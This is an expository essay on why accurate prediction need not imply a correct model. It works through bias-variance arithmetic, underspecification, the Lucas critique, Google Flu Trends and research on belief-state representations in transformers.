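Breiman's three equations had equal errors. A false model can also have a lower error than the true one, and Shmueli (2010) sets out the simple arithmetic behind this in *To Explain or to Predict?*. She separates explanatory modelling, which uses data to test a causal theory, from predictive modelling, which uses data to predict new observations. Researchers often assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. She cites a survey of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, in which only 52 empirical papers made predictive claims and only seven of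 those tested prediction properly.

The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the variation that would remain even if the analyst knew the true formula. Bias is how far off the model would be on average, over many possible samples, because its form is wrong. Variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample because the analyst has to estimate the weights from limited data. Someone testing a theory wants the bias as close to zero as possible, while a forecaster only wants the total error to be small and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

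Suppose that nature works by

*y* = *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + noise,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. Two analysts each have the same 20 observations. One knows the true form and estimates both weights. The other wrongly believes that *x*₂ has no effect, leaves it out, and estimates only the weight on *x*₁.

The noise adds 1 to each model's expected squared error. Leaving out *x*₂ adds 0.1² = 0.01 in squared bias. Each estimated weight adds roughly the noise variance divided by the number of observations, or 1/20 = 0.05.

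| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True form, two weights | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| False form, *x*₂ left out | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

The false model predicts better until there are about 100 observations, when its advantage from lower variance shrinks to 0.01 and the two models are equally accurate. With 1,000 observations the true model predicts better, with a prediction error of about 1.002 compared with 1.011 for the false one.

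With 20 observations, the true model can predict worse than the false one even when conditions change. Suppose someone sets *x*₂ to 10, far outside its usual range. The false model leaves out a real effect of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which adds 1 to its squared error. The true model multiplies 10 by a badly estimated weight, which adds about 10² × 0.05 = 5. About one time in three, an analyst who knows the true form will even estimate a negative weight for *x*₂ and predict a change in the wrong direction. With 1,000 observations, the true model's added error drops to 0.1, while the false model's stays at 1. The right form of equation is of little use without precise estimates of its numbers. The neighbour's sunrise formula worked at 60° north because astronomers had already measured the tilt of the Earth's axis very precisely.

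Shmueli lists the conditions that favour a model that omits some variables: noisy data, a small sample, omitted variables with weak effects or a narrow range, and predictors strongly correlated with each other. Much research in medicine and social science meets several of these conditions. She concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are separate qualities, and that researchers should report both.

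She still thinks prediction is useful for science. The best predictive model available, even if it explains nothing, gives a rough idea of how predictable something is. If a theory-based model predicts much less accurately, there is probably more to discover. If it comes close, further research may add only a little.

### Underspecification

In Shmueli's case the two analysts chose different models, but with neural networks the same code and data can produce different models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Engineers usually treat these predictors as interchangeable.

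One of their illustrations is the early part of an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person passes the disease to *β* others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for *D* days, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. Take two diseases, with figures chosen for convenience. The first has *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and the second has *β* = 0.6 and *D* = 2.5. Both rates are 0.2 a day, so the two curves are almost identical for the first few weeks, and testing predictions on held-out days from those weeks would not distinguish them. The difference matters to a hospital planner, because about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first disease, and about 6 per cent at the peak of the second.

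Here the mechanism has the right form in both versions, and a difference in a single number is enough to make their forecasts diverge. Equal accuracy leaves far more undetermined in image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of the network ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs, but their accuracies spread much further apart on stress tests with altered images, such as pixelated ones. Networks that used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, and did so equally well, varied in how much they depended on the timing of laboratory tests, which reflects a hospital's routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys.

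This is Breiman's experiment with 100 runs of a small network, on a much larger scale and with a test he did not report. His runs gave different pictures of the data at the same error. The later networks also behaved differently from one another when conditions changed, so their differences mattered in practice. We therefore can't tell from a high held-out score alone which features a particular network relies on, since another copy with the same score may rely on others.

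A stress test checks only for failures that someone thought of, such as failure on pixelated images, so a network that passes may still fail in other ways. Requiring networks to pass still rules out some of the candidates, whereas an ordinary held-out score had ruled out none of these fifty.

Later researchers have studied the problem mostly in medicine. One analysis looked at medical imaging papers that claim a new method beats an old one. It estimated that 86 per cent of the papers on classification, and 53 per cent of those on outlining organs or tumours, had more than a 5 per cent risk of making a false claim. That analysis did not account for differences between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds these differences in a simulation and finds that researchers need even stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another.

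*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) tests a model of prostate cancer risk against what doctors would expect. It varies one measurement at a time and checks whether the predicted risk moves steadily in one direction or reverses. A model can be accurate overall and still fail this test, for instance if it predicts lower risk as a worrying measurement gets worse. Doctors can spot that mistake without a full account of the disease, because they only need to know whether risk should rise or fall with that measurement.

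## Economic forecasts and Google Flu Trends: prediction when conditions change

Economists worried about failures like those of the fifty image classifiers long before image classifiers existed. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain the problem. Someone who drives along a flat, dry road, noting how far down the pedal is and what top speed the car reaches, can find a very accurate relation between the two. The driver can use this relation to drive at a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any part of the car changes.

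A simplified car shows why. Suppose the engine pushes with 100 newtons for each millimetre of pedal, and air resistance is 0.5 times the square of the speed in metres per second. At a steady speed on the flat the two forces balance, so

speed = √(200 × pedal).

With the pedal down 4.5 mm, the car travels at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. On a gentle hill, gravity pulls it back with 200 newtons. That leaves only 250 of the engine's 450 newtons to overcome air resistance, and the speed falls to about 80 km/h. The driver's formula still gives 108 km/h. Someone who knew the engine and air-resistance equations separately could add the hill's force without changing either equation.

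Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it survives changes elsewhere in the system. The laws of friction are much more autonomous than a formula relating a car's gas pedal to its speed. He also noticed that economists may choose less autonomous relations because they fit past data. When several causes have happened to move together for years, a simple formula fits as well as the full theory, so researchers drop the parts of the theory that would have explained what happens when those causes stop moving together.

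### Forecasting without a theory

By the early 1970s American economists had large structural models, with separate equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. They often judged them by their forecasts. In *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, Cooper (1972) set out to compare the forecasts of all the quarterly models then available.

Competing methods included autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past. A simple one might forecast next quarter's growth as 1 per cent plus 0.6 times this quarter's, so growth of 4 per cent gives a forecast of 3.4 per cent. That equation does not represent households or firms, yet Nelson (1972) found in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* that such equations rivalled one of the best-known structural models. In 1980 Christopher Sims proposed predicting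 each of a handful of variables from the recent past of all of them. He argued that the large models relied on theoretical restrictions that nobody had good reason to believe.

These contests were a little unfair to the large models, because professional forecasters used judgement to adjust the results of the published equations. Robert Lucas notes in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that one well-known group, at Wharton, forecast better than its own published model. He thought the growing sophistication of the "naive" rivals showed how good the large models had become.

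### The Lucas critique

Lucas accepted that the large economic models forecast well, but he objected to using them to choose policies. Their equations summarise decisions by people who look ahead, and people who expect a different policy will decide differently, so a change in policy can change the equations. The standard view assumes that the equations stay fixed whatever the government does. If that were true, accurate short-term forecasts would imply reliable policy advice.

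Take the relation between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve. Suppose that firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected, so that, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For twenty years people expect 2 per cent inflation, while the actual rate varies from year to year. An economist who has no data on expectations regresses unemployment on inflation and gets

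unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

This fits every year exactly, and it would also fit any held-out year from the same period. The government takes it to mean that accepting 4 per cent inflation will bring 4 per cent unemployment, and adopts 4 per cent inflation as a lasting policy.

| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Regression's forecast of unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
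| Ordinary year | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One surprising year | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lasting policy, once people expect it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The forecaster soon notices the errors and raises the constant in the regression from 6 to 7, which makes the forecasts accurate again. Lucas points out that real forecasters routinely made this kind of repair, and he considered it sensible. But the repaired equation now predicts 4 per cent unemployment at 6 per cent inflation, and a government that raises inflation to 6 per cent on that basis will again get higher unemployment than it expected. The forecaster can therefore be accurate in almost every year and still give bad advice about each new policy.

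Lucas also discusses consumer spending, using a theory in which people spend a fixed share of their long-run income. Suppose that share is 90 per cent, the current year counts for 5 per cent of long-run income and later years for 95 per cent, and people have learned to treat 40 cents of each unexpected dollar as lasting. They will immediately spend 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4), or about 39 cents, of an unexpected dollar. A regression on past data would give that figure, which is accurate for the past but wrong for both a one-off rebate and a permanent tax cut. If the government announces a one-off rebate, people know that none of it will last, so they spend 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 cents of each dollar. If it announces a permanent tax cut and people believe it, they spend 90 cents of each dollar.

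Lucas concluded that simulating policies with the existing models could, in principle, provide no useful information about what would actually happen. That seems too strong for a brief change of policy, since the regression in the table correctly predicts the surprising year, and Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. Other economists tried to repair the models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* presents a way to simulate policies in an existing model while letting people's expectations respond to the policy, and applies it to two models, including the one Nelson had tested.

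### Observing and intervening

Statisticians now express the difference between forecasting and policy advice with two probabilities. Forecasting uses P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* when somebody observes *x*, while policy advice uses P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if somebody sets *x* from outside. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

The economist's regression estimated P(unemployment | inflation) for a period when people expected 2 per cent inflation. In that period, every year with 4 per cent inflation had 4 per cent unemployment. The government needed P(unemployment | do(a lasting policy of 4 per cent inflation)), and under that policy unemployment settles at 5 per cent. The regression would have given the right answer if the government had raised inflation to 4 per cent for a single year by surprise, because a deliberate surprise affects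 hiring in the same way as an accidental one. The effect on unemployment therefore depends on whether the government sets one year's inflation or the rule that inflation will follow from then on.

P(*y* | *x*) can change as well. Under the new policy, anyone who merely observes a year of 4 per cent inflation should expect 5 per cent unemployment. A participant in the discussions printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* made the general point that when an economic regime changes, a parameter may stay the same while the expected value of *y* for a given *x* changes. In the example, that parameter is the half-point fall in unemployment for each point of unexpected inflation.

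### How Google estimated flu

A forecaster who never intervenes needs only P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome *y* given an observation *x*. Google Flu Trends is a well-documented case of that probability changing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that involve a flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one or two weeks late. In November 2008 Google began publishing estimates of that share based on people's searches, with a delay of about a day.

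Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States and worked out each one's share of all searches, week by week, from 2003. They then tested every search term on its own as a predictor of flu in each of nine regions, using the equation

log(*I* / (1 − *I*)) = *α* × log(*Q* / (1 − *Q*)) + error,

where *I* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and *Q* is the share of searches. They had 128 weeks of data for each region. A computer fitted the equation to three quarters of the weeks and checked it on the rest, in rotation, and ranked the terms by their average correlation with the CDC's figures. Adding together the top 45 terms gave the best results on held-out weeks.

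The method behind Google Flu Trends used no knowledge of influenza. Terms about high-school basketball, which Americans play in winter, reached the top 100 search terms but not the final list. The model had an average correlation of .90 with the CDC's figures over the period used to build it, and .97 over 42 later weeks that the engineers had set aside.

With 50 million search terms and only 128 weeks of data, some terms were bound to match flu by chance. But if every series had been random noise, the best of them would have had a correlation of only about .45 with flu. A term whose searches rise every winter can correlate much more strongly, and it will keep passing held-out tests as long as flu also comes every winter.

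### The misses of 2009 and 2013

In spring 2009 a new strain, the H1N1 "swine flu", broke out as the usual season was ending. The model missed the first wave. Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011) that the model's correlation with the CDC's figures fell to .29 between March and August. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48 per cent of the model's search volume, and searches about flu symptoms only 8 per cent. During the pandemic people searched less for the complications, so the estimates were too low.

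Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 terms, and most of the search volume now came from searches about flu symptoms. The new version had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave, but Google had used that wave to build it, so its later performance is better evidence. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared how well each version matched national figures during the period used to build it and afterwards. R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the original and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the replacement.

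The replacement did well that autumn, estimating a peak of 7.1 per cent of doctor visits when the actual peak was 7.7. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated a peak of 10.6 per cent when the CDC's figure was 6.1. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that this peak also came three weeks late. Even so, Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 for that season. Their R² measured how closely the estimates and the CDC's figures rose and fell together after a regression had rescaled one to fit the other, so a model could score well while greatly overestimating the number of sick people.

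David Lazer, a political scientist, and three colleagues published the best-known analysis of what went wrong in 2014. They found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so a single bad winter was unlikely to explain the errors. For comparison, they built a simple model from the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year. Google's estimates were wrong by an average of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the simple model. Even three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates from up-to-date searches.

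They blamed the way the original model was built and Google's repeated changes to its search engine. The model was "part flu detector, part winter detector", they wrote, because its builders had searched so many terms for a match to so few data points. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Either change could have led people who were not ill to make more of the searches that the model counted.

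Many people had instead blamed the overestimates on frightening news coverage, a risk Google's engineers had warned about when they introduced the method. Lazer and his colleagues accepted that news coverage might have contributed in 2012–13, but they did not think it could explain two years of overestimates. They had to infer part of their own explanation because Google never published its list of search terms. Their best evidence was that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

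The searches did contain information about flu. When Lazer and his colleagues combined Google's estimates with the CDC's delayed figures and corrected for Google's recent errors, the average error fell to 0.23 points, a quarter less than with the delayed figures alone. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stress that the flaws are not inherent to big data. Google recalibrated the model again for the 2013–14 season but stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance.

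Google's model lacked the mechanism of flu, but this does not explain why it failed, since the simple rival also contained nothing about viruses or infection and was more accurate. The rival had the advantage of using recent counts of the thing it was predicting, so when flu behaved unusually, its inputs soon changed too. The autoregressions of the 1970s had the same advantage over structural models.

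### When prediction is enough

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy decisions need only a prediction. They compared someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs only a forecast, with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, who needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

The same data can help people prepare for an outcome and be useless for changing it. In an imaginary village, people dance only when clouds are gathering. It rains on 80 per cent of the days when they dance and on 10 per cent of the others. For a visitor, carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of trouble and getting soaked is 5. Going without an umbrella on a dancing day means 0.8 × 5 = 4 units of trouble on average, so she should carry one. On any other day it means 0.5, so she should leave it at home. She can make this decision throughout her stay just by watching the dancers. But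 a farmer in a drought who pays for a dance on a clear day gets no more rain than before, because P(rain | dance) is 0.8 while P(rain | do(dance)) is just the usual chance of rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues used hip and knee replacement as their medical example. Patients take months to recover from the operation, so it does little good to someone who will soon die of something else. To avoid operating on such patients, a doctor needs an accurate forecast of who will die within the year, and the forecast is just as useful if nobody knows why it works.

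This is a good answer to anyone who demands a causal model for every decision. It doesn't remove the problem of changing conditions, though. A hospital that used Google's estimates to decide how many nurses to call in was making an umbrella decision, since its staffing would not affect how many people had flu, and in early 2013 it would have called in far too many. (Some theorems do link good performance under a wide enough range of changes to having a causal model.)

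### Using black boxes to improve theories

Economists have also begun to use accurate black boxes to find out what their theories are missing. Shmueli had suggested that the best available predictor shows how much a theory leaves to discover. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure of this, called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

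A theory's completeness is how much it reduces the error of a crude guess, as a share of the reduction the best achievable predictor would make. A flexible machine-learning model often stands in for that predictor. If the crude guess has an error of 40, the theory 30 and the machine-learning model 20, the theory is 50 per cent complete. When completeness is close to 100 per cent, better predictions will need new measurements.

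Prospect theory says that people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. By this measure, it is nearly complete for predicting how much people think a simple two-prize gamble is worth. But a theory can also score well by being flexible enough to fit almost anything. To check for this, researchers fitted prospect theory to randomly generated patterns of behaviour. It scored only 0.28 on a scale from 0, for a theory that can fit any pattern, to 1, for a theory that fits them no better than a crude baseline. Its success with two-prize gambles is therefore weak evidence that it has the right structure. The theory rules out more when gambles have more prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

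When a machine predicts better than a theory, researchers can look for what the theory missed in the cases where only the machine is right. Liang and a colleague did this for simple games in which two players choose at the same time. The leading theory assumed that each player picks the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random. The researchers had to work out for themselves that people were avoiding risky choices in the games that only the machine predicted correctly. When they added risk aversion to the theory, it matched the machine's accuracy and also predicted well in other games.

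They also trained an algorithm to predict which games the original theory would get wrong, used it to pick new games, and had people play them. The theory did predict poorly in those games. It had looked better in earlier experiments partly because of the games experimenters had happened to choose.

Liang describes a comparison of models of risky choice in which black boxes predicted better than economic theories when the training and test data came from the same domain, but worse when they were trained on one domain and tested on another. The theories had the advantage when the new domain involved different gambles. A separate study of cash payments to poor families likewise found that structural models gave better policy recommendations for new settings than black boxes did. Liang cautions that more such studies are needed to establish how widely this holds.

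## A hidden process with known states: what the best predictor must encode

Sutskever's claim that predicting well requires representing whatever produces the data is most plausible for a perfect forecaster. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast of an eviction or a flu season would be, so those cases can't show what a perfect forecaster would have to represent. To test the claim, researchers use artificial processes whose workings they know completely.

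The theory comes from computational mechanics, a field that *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces to methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids.

### Causal states

Imagine a source that produces an endless string of 0s and 1s, and a forecaster who has seen the whole string so far. The physicist James Crutchfield and a colleague proposed in 1989 that the forecaster can sort all possible pasts into groups. Two pasts belong to the same group, or causal state, if

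P(future | one past) = P(future | other past)

for every possible future of every length. (In computer science, the Myhill–Nerode theorem defines states in much the same way for sequences that are simply allowed or forbidden.)

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that a forecaster who knows only the current causal state predicts as well as one who remembers the whole past. They also proved that any other method that predicts equally well must distinguish the causal states. A method that treats two pasts as the same must give both the same probabilities. If the correct probabilities differ, the method is wrong for at least one of the pasts, and its average log score gets worse.

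A predictor can distinguish the causal states simply by storing every symbol the source has produced, because the full past determines the state. So perfect prediction guarantees only that the predictor holds enough information to work out the state. Tracking just the causal states takes the least memory of any method that predicts equally well. To conclude that a predictor has compressed the past into those states, we must also assume that its memory is limited.

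The word "causal" also suggests more than the definition contains. Shalizi and Crutchfield use it in what they call the weakest mathematical sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. In the village where people dance when clouds gather, the chance of rain after a past that ends in dancing differs from the chance after one that does not. The two pasts therefore belong to different causal states, although the dance has no effect on the weather. The proofs also assume that the statistics of the process never change.

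### The Even process

The Even process is a standard example with two hidden states, A and B. An observer sees only the 0s and 1s it produces. In state A, it is equally likely to produce a 0 and stay in A or to produce a 1 and move to B. In state B, it always produces a 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in pairs, as in 0110011110.

The process enters B only from A, and only half the time, so it spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. In A the next digit is a fair coin toss, which costs even the best forecaster 1 bit. In B the next digit is certain and costs nothing. The best possible average is therefore

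(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3 of a bit.

To predict as well as possible, a forecaster only needs to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (state A) or odd (state B).

Suppose another forecaster uses a lookup table with the best probabilities for each of the 232 ten-digit strings that can occur. If any of the last ten digits is a 0, the number of 1s after the most recent 0 reveals the state, so the table's entry is exactly right. The table falls short only when all ten digits are 1s. From either starting state, this requires the coin to produce a 1 five times in a row, which has probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

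After ten 1s, the process is still in A with probability 2/3 and in B with probability 1/3. The best the table can do is to give another 1 a probability of 2/3, which costs 0.918 bits on average. A forecaster who knew the state would average 0.667. Over the whole string, the table's extra cost is

(0.918 − 0.667) / 32 ≈ 0.008 bits a digit.

| Forecaster | Memory, in bits | Average log score, in bits |
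|---|---|---|
| Knows only how common 1s are | 0 | 0.918 |
| Looks up the last ten digits | 7.56 | 0.675 |
| Tracks the two states | 0.918 | 0.667 |

Memory here is the average number of bits needed to record which row or state the forecaster is in. The table needs eight times as much memory as the two states, but it would look almost perfect on held-out data. A table of the last twenty digits would have 28,656 rows, and its prediction loss would be only about 0.0002 bits above that of the best predictor. For the Even process, some finite table can reach any score short of perfect. A table for language would become impossibly large long before it came that close, so the argument for an internal model is stronger for language.

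A better test is to compare the forecasters on cases that hardly affect the average. After a 0 and eleven 1s, the process must be in B. The forecaster who tracks the states is certain that another 1 will follow, while the table still gives it a probability of 2/3. The gap in their average scores would also widen if the coin in state A began to give a 1 on 95 per cent of tosses and both forecasters learned the new probabilities. The last ten digits would then all be 1s about 77 per cent of the time, and the table's score would be 13 per cent worse than the best possible, instead of 1 per cent.

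A forecaster who tracks both states may still know little about how the digits are produced. A machine that alternated between two fair coins in state A would have more internal states than the Even process but would produce digits with the same statistics. Knowing which coin came next would not help predict them. It would help if someone replaced one of the coins with a weighted one, but the forecaster could not have learned about the alternation from the old digits, however accurately it predicted them.

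### Belief states in a transformer

Until the first 0 appears, an observer of the Even process can't be sure of the state. The best she can do is to keep a probability for each state and update it as digits arrive. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. If *η* is the current list, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of producing symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state, then the new list is

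*η*′ = *η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of *η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾).

She starts with a probability of 2/3 for A. If the first digit is a 1, the process either was in A and moved to B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or was in B and moved to A, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The two are equally likely, so the probability of A is now 1/2. Another 1 brings it back to 2/3. When she sees the first 0, she knows the process is in A, and from then on she always knows the state.

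In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a small four-layer transformer to predict a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two. It then produces the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

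Any letter can come from any state, so an observer of Mess3 never becomes certain of the hidden state. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers recorded the network's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer adds to and passes on, and fitted a linear probe to predict the correct belief states from those numbers. The probe reproduced the fractal, including on the 80 per cent of the data held out of the fitting. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and refitted the probe, its outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not created the pattern itself.

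The fractal is a memorable picture, but it adds little to the fact that the network predicted Mess3 well. Working through the probabilities above gives

P(next letter) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(that letter's state).

Anyone with accurate probabilities for the next letter can therefore solve for the belief state, just as one can recover the sun's declination from the farmer's sunrise table. (The network's final activity determines the logarithms of these probabilities, so it was not inevitable that a linear probe would work.)

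A second process, called RRXOR, gives better evidence. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins and has just seen its first bit. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But after a 0 the next two bits will be 00 or 11, and after a 1 they will be 01 or 10. The two pasts therefore belong to different causal states, even though they give the same prediction for the next bit.

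Shai and colleagues measured the distances between RRXOR belief states in the network's activity. These distances matched those between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Although training rewarded only next-bit prediction, the network's activity also preserved distinctions useful for predicting later bits. The probe could recover these distinctions only from all the layers together.

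Their explanation is that a distinction with no bearing on the next symbol may affect a later one, which a network that had lost the distinction would predict less well. For a recurrent network, which carries a fixed memory from one step to the next, this follows from Shalizi and Crutchfield's results. A transformer can look back at the earlier symbols at every step, so it could recompute whatever it needs, and Shai and colleagues concede that the implication is "much less obvious" there. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly, although its belief states are not laid out linearly. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require a linear arrangement, and the trained network's inductive bias must be partly responsible for it.

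### From decodable to used

The 2024 experiments showed that belief states could be decoded from small networks, but did not test whether the networks used them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers on the joint output of two simple random machines, each responding to what the other had just produced. A probe recovered the belief state for each machine with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the part of the network's activity that carried the belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the prediction about 98 per cent of the way from the original to the one that the new belief implied.

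When the belief was only partly replaced, the prediction changed only partly, as one would expect if the network computed its predictions from the belief. But the method did not work on every process tested, and all the data were artificial.

Ehrlich and colleagues also found that the networks stored these beliefs compactly. Three machines with nine states each have 9³ = 729 joint states, so a belief about all of them together takes 728 numbers, while a separate belief for each machine takes only 3 × 8 = 24 in total. With three or more machines, the number of dimensions that held most of the networks' activity was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. But Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as agents responding to one another, so finding separate beliefs inside a network doesn't show that separate agents produced the data.

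Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, had earlier found the same compact representation for independent parts. Early in training, the networks tended to track parts separately even when the parts were not independent and this made their predictions less accurate. A network that has not yet reached the best possible score may therefore model a simpler world than the one that generated its data.

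These researchers had trained their networks on the same processes they tested. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six ordinary open language models prompts of 20,000 symbols generated by hidden processes. They designed most of the processes for the study and chose 40 that the models could learn to predict well from the prompt alone. In each model, probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

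Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as accurately as a table based on the last three to five symbols. For most of the models and processes, a simple readout fitted to the activity predicted better than the model did, so the models evidently held information that they didn't fully use. The researchers also changed the activity along the directions the probes had found. Inserting a suitable belief state kept the predictions about as good as usual, but inserting an unrelated one made them much worse. The models therefore used something in those directions, though it may have been only the probabilities for the next symbol, which a belief state includes.

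Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known one. He nudged a language model in one of eight directions as it wrote. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every twenty words he moved to a neighbouring one. A small transformer trained on this text scored an R² of 0.49 for the correct beliefs about the current direction. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising the directions, and only about 0.08 came from learning how they followed one another.

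*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an existing language model that had not been trained on a hidden process with known states. It found 13 candidate groups of features, each associated with a geometric shape, but position within the shape helped with prediction in only a few of them. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

### The good regulator theorem

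A forecaster of the Even process does not affect it. Zhu distinguishes such passive predictive models from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Several theorems derive an internal model from successful action rather than from accurate prediction.

The oldest is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome as steady as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way, which means its action is a function of the system's state.

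The theorem shows much less than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a room at 20 degrees and has a card that lists the right heater setting for every outdoor temperature. The card meets the theorem's definition of a model, although it contains nothing about heat or walls. If one setting were best at every outdoor temperature, a heater stuck at that setting would also count as a model. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state, so it never has to infer it.

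John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a repair to the good regulator theorem in 2021. His regulator receives evidence about a hidden state and has to condense it into a memory before it receives its task. Wentworth showed that if the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory must store the probability of every possible state given the evidence, which is a belief state.

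For example, suppose a harbour pilot studies clues about the depth of a channel and writes a short note before learning which ship she must bring in. If the ship is always a rowing boat, the note can be blank. If it could be a ship of any size with a cargo of any value, she needs to write more than "probably deep enough", because for some combination of ship and cargo the right decision will depend on exactly how probable each depth is. This conclusion depends on the range of tasks, on the pilot always making the best choice, and on the note being too short to hold all the clues.

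### Agents that cope with change

A theorem published in 2024 by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind concerns an agent making a decision whose payoff depends on other variables in its environment. Someone intervenes on those variables and tells the agent what has changed. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent chooses well under a large enough range of such changes, anyone who can see its choices can work out an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. The closer the choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the model.

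The visitor with the umbrella shows how choices can reveal a causal model. If people in the village dance on one day in ten, it rains on 17 per cent of days overall, since 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Under ordinary conditions, the visitor makes the same choices whether or not she treats dancing as a cause of rain. Her choices differ if someone pays the villagers to dance every day, whatever the weather, and she hears about it. If she still carries her umbrella whenever people dance, she is acting as if dancing brings rain. If she leaves it at home, she is acting as if it doesn't, because the expected loss from a 17 per cent chance of a soaking is 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 units, less than the loss of 1 unit from carrying an umbrella.

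The theorem is a kind of converse to the Lucas critique. It implies that an adviser whose decisions stayed good under every change of policy would have to have the causal relations right. But its requirements are demanding. The agent must do well across a wide range of changes and know what each change is. In the main result, the agent's decision also can't influence the other variables that determine the payoff, which excludes many ordinary kinds of action. A network that predicts very well under one set of conditions meets none of these requirements.

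In 2025, Richens and three colleagues proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that the environment's rules stay fixed. If the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent on every goal in a large set of multi-step goals, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

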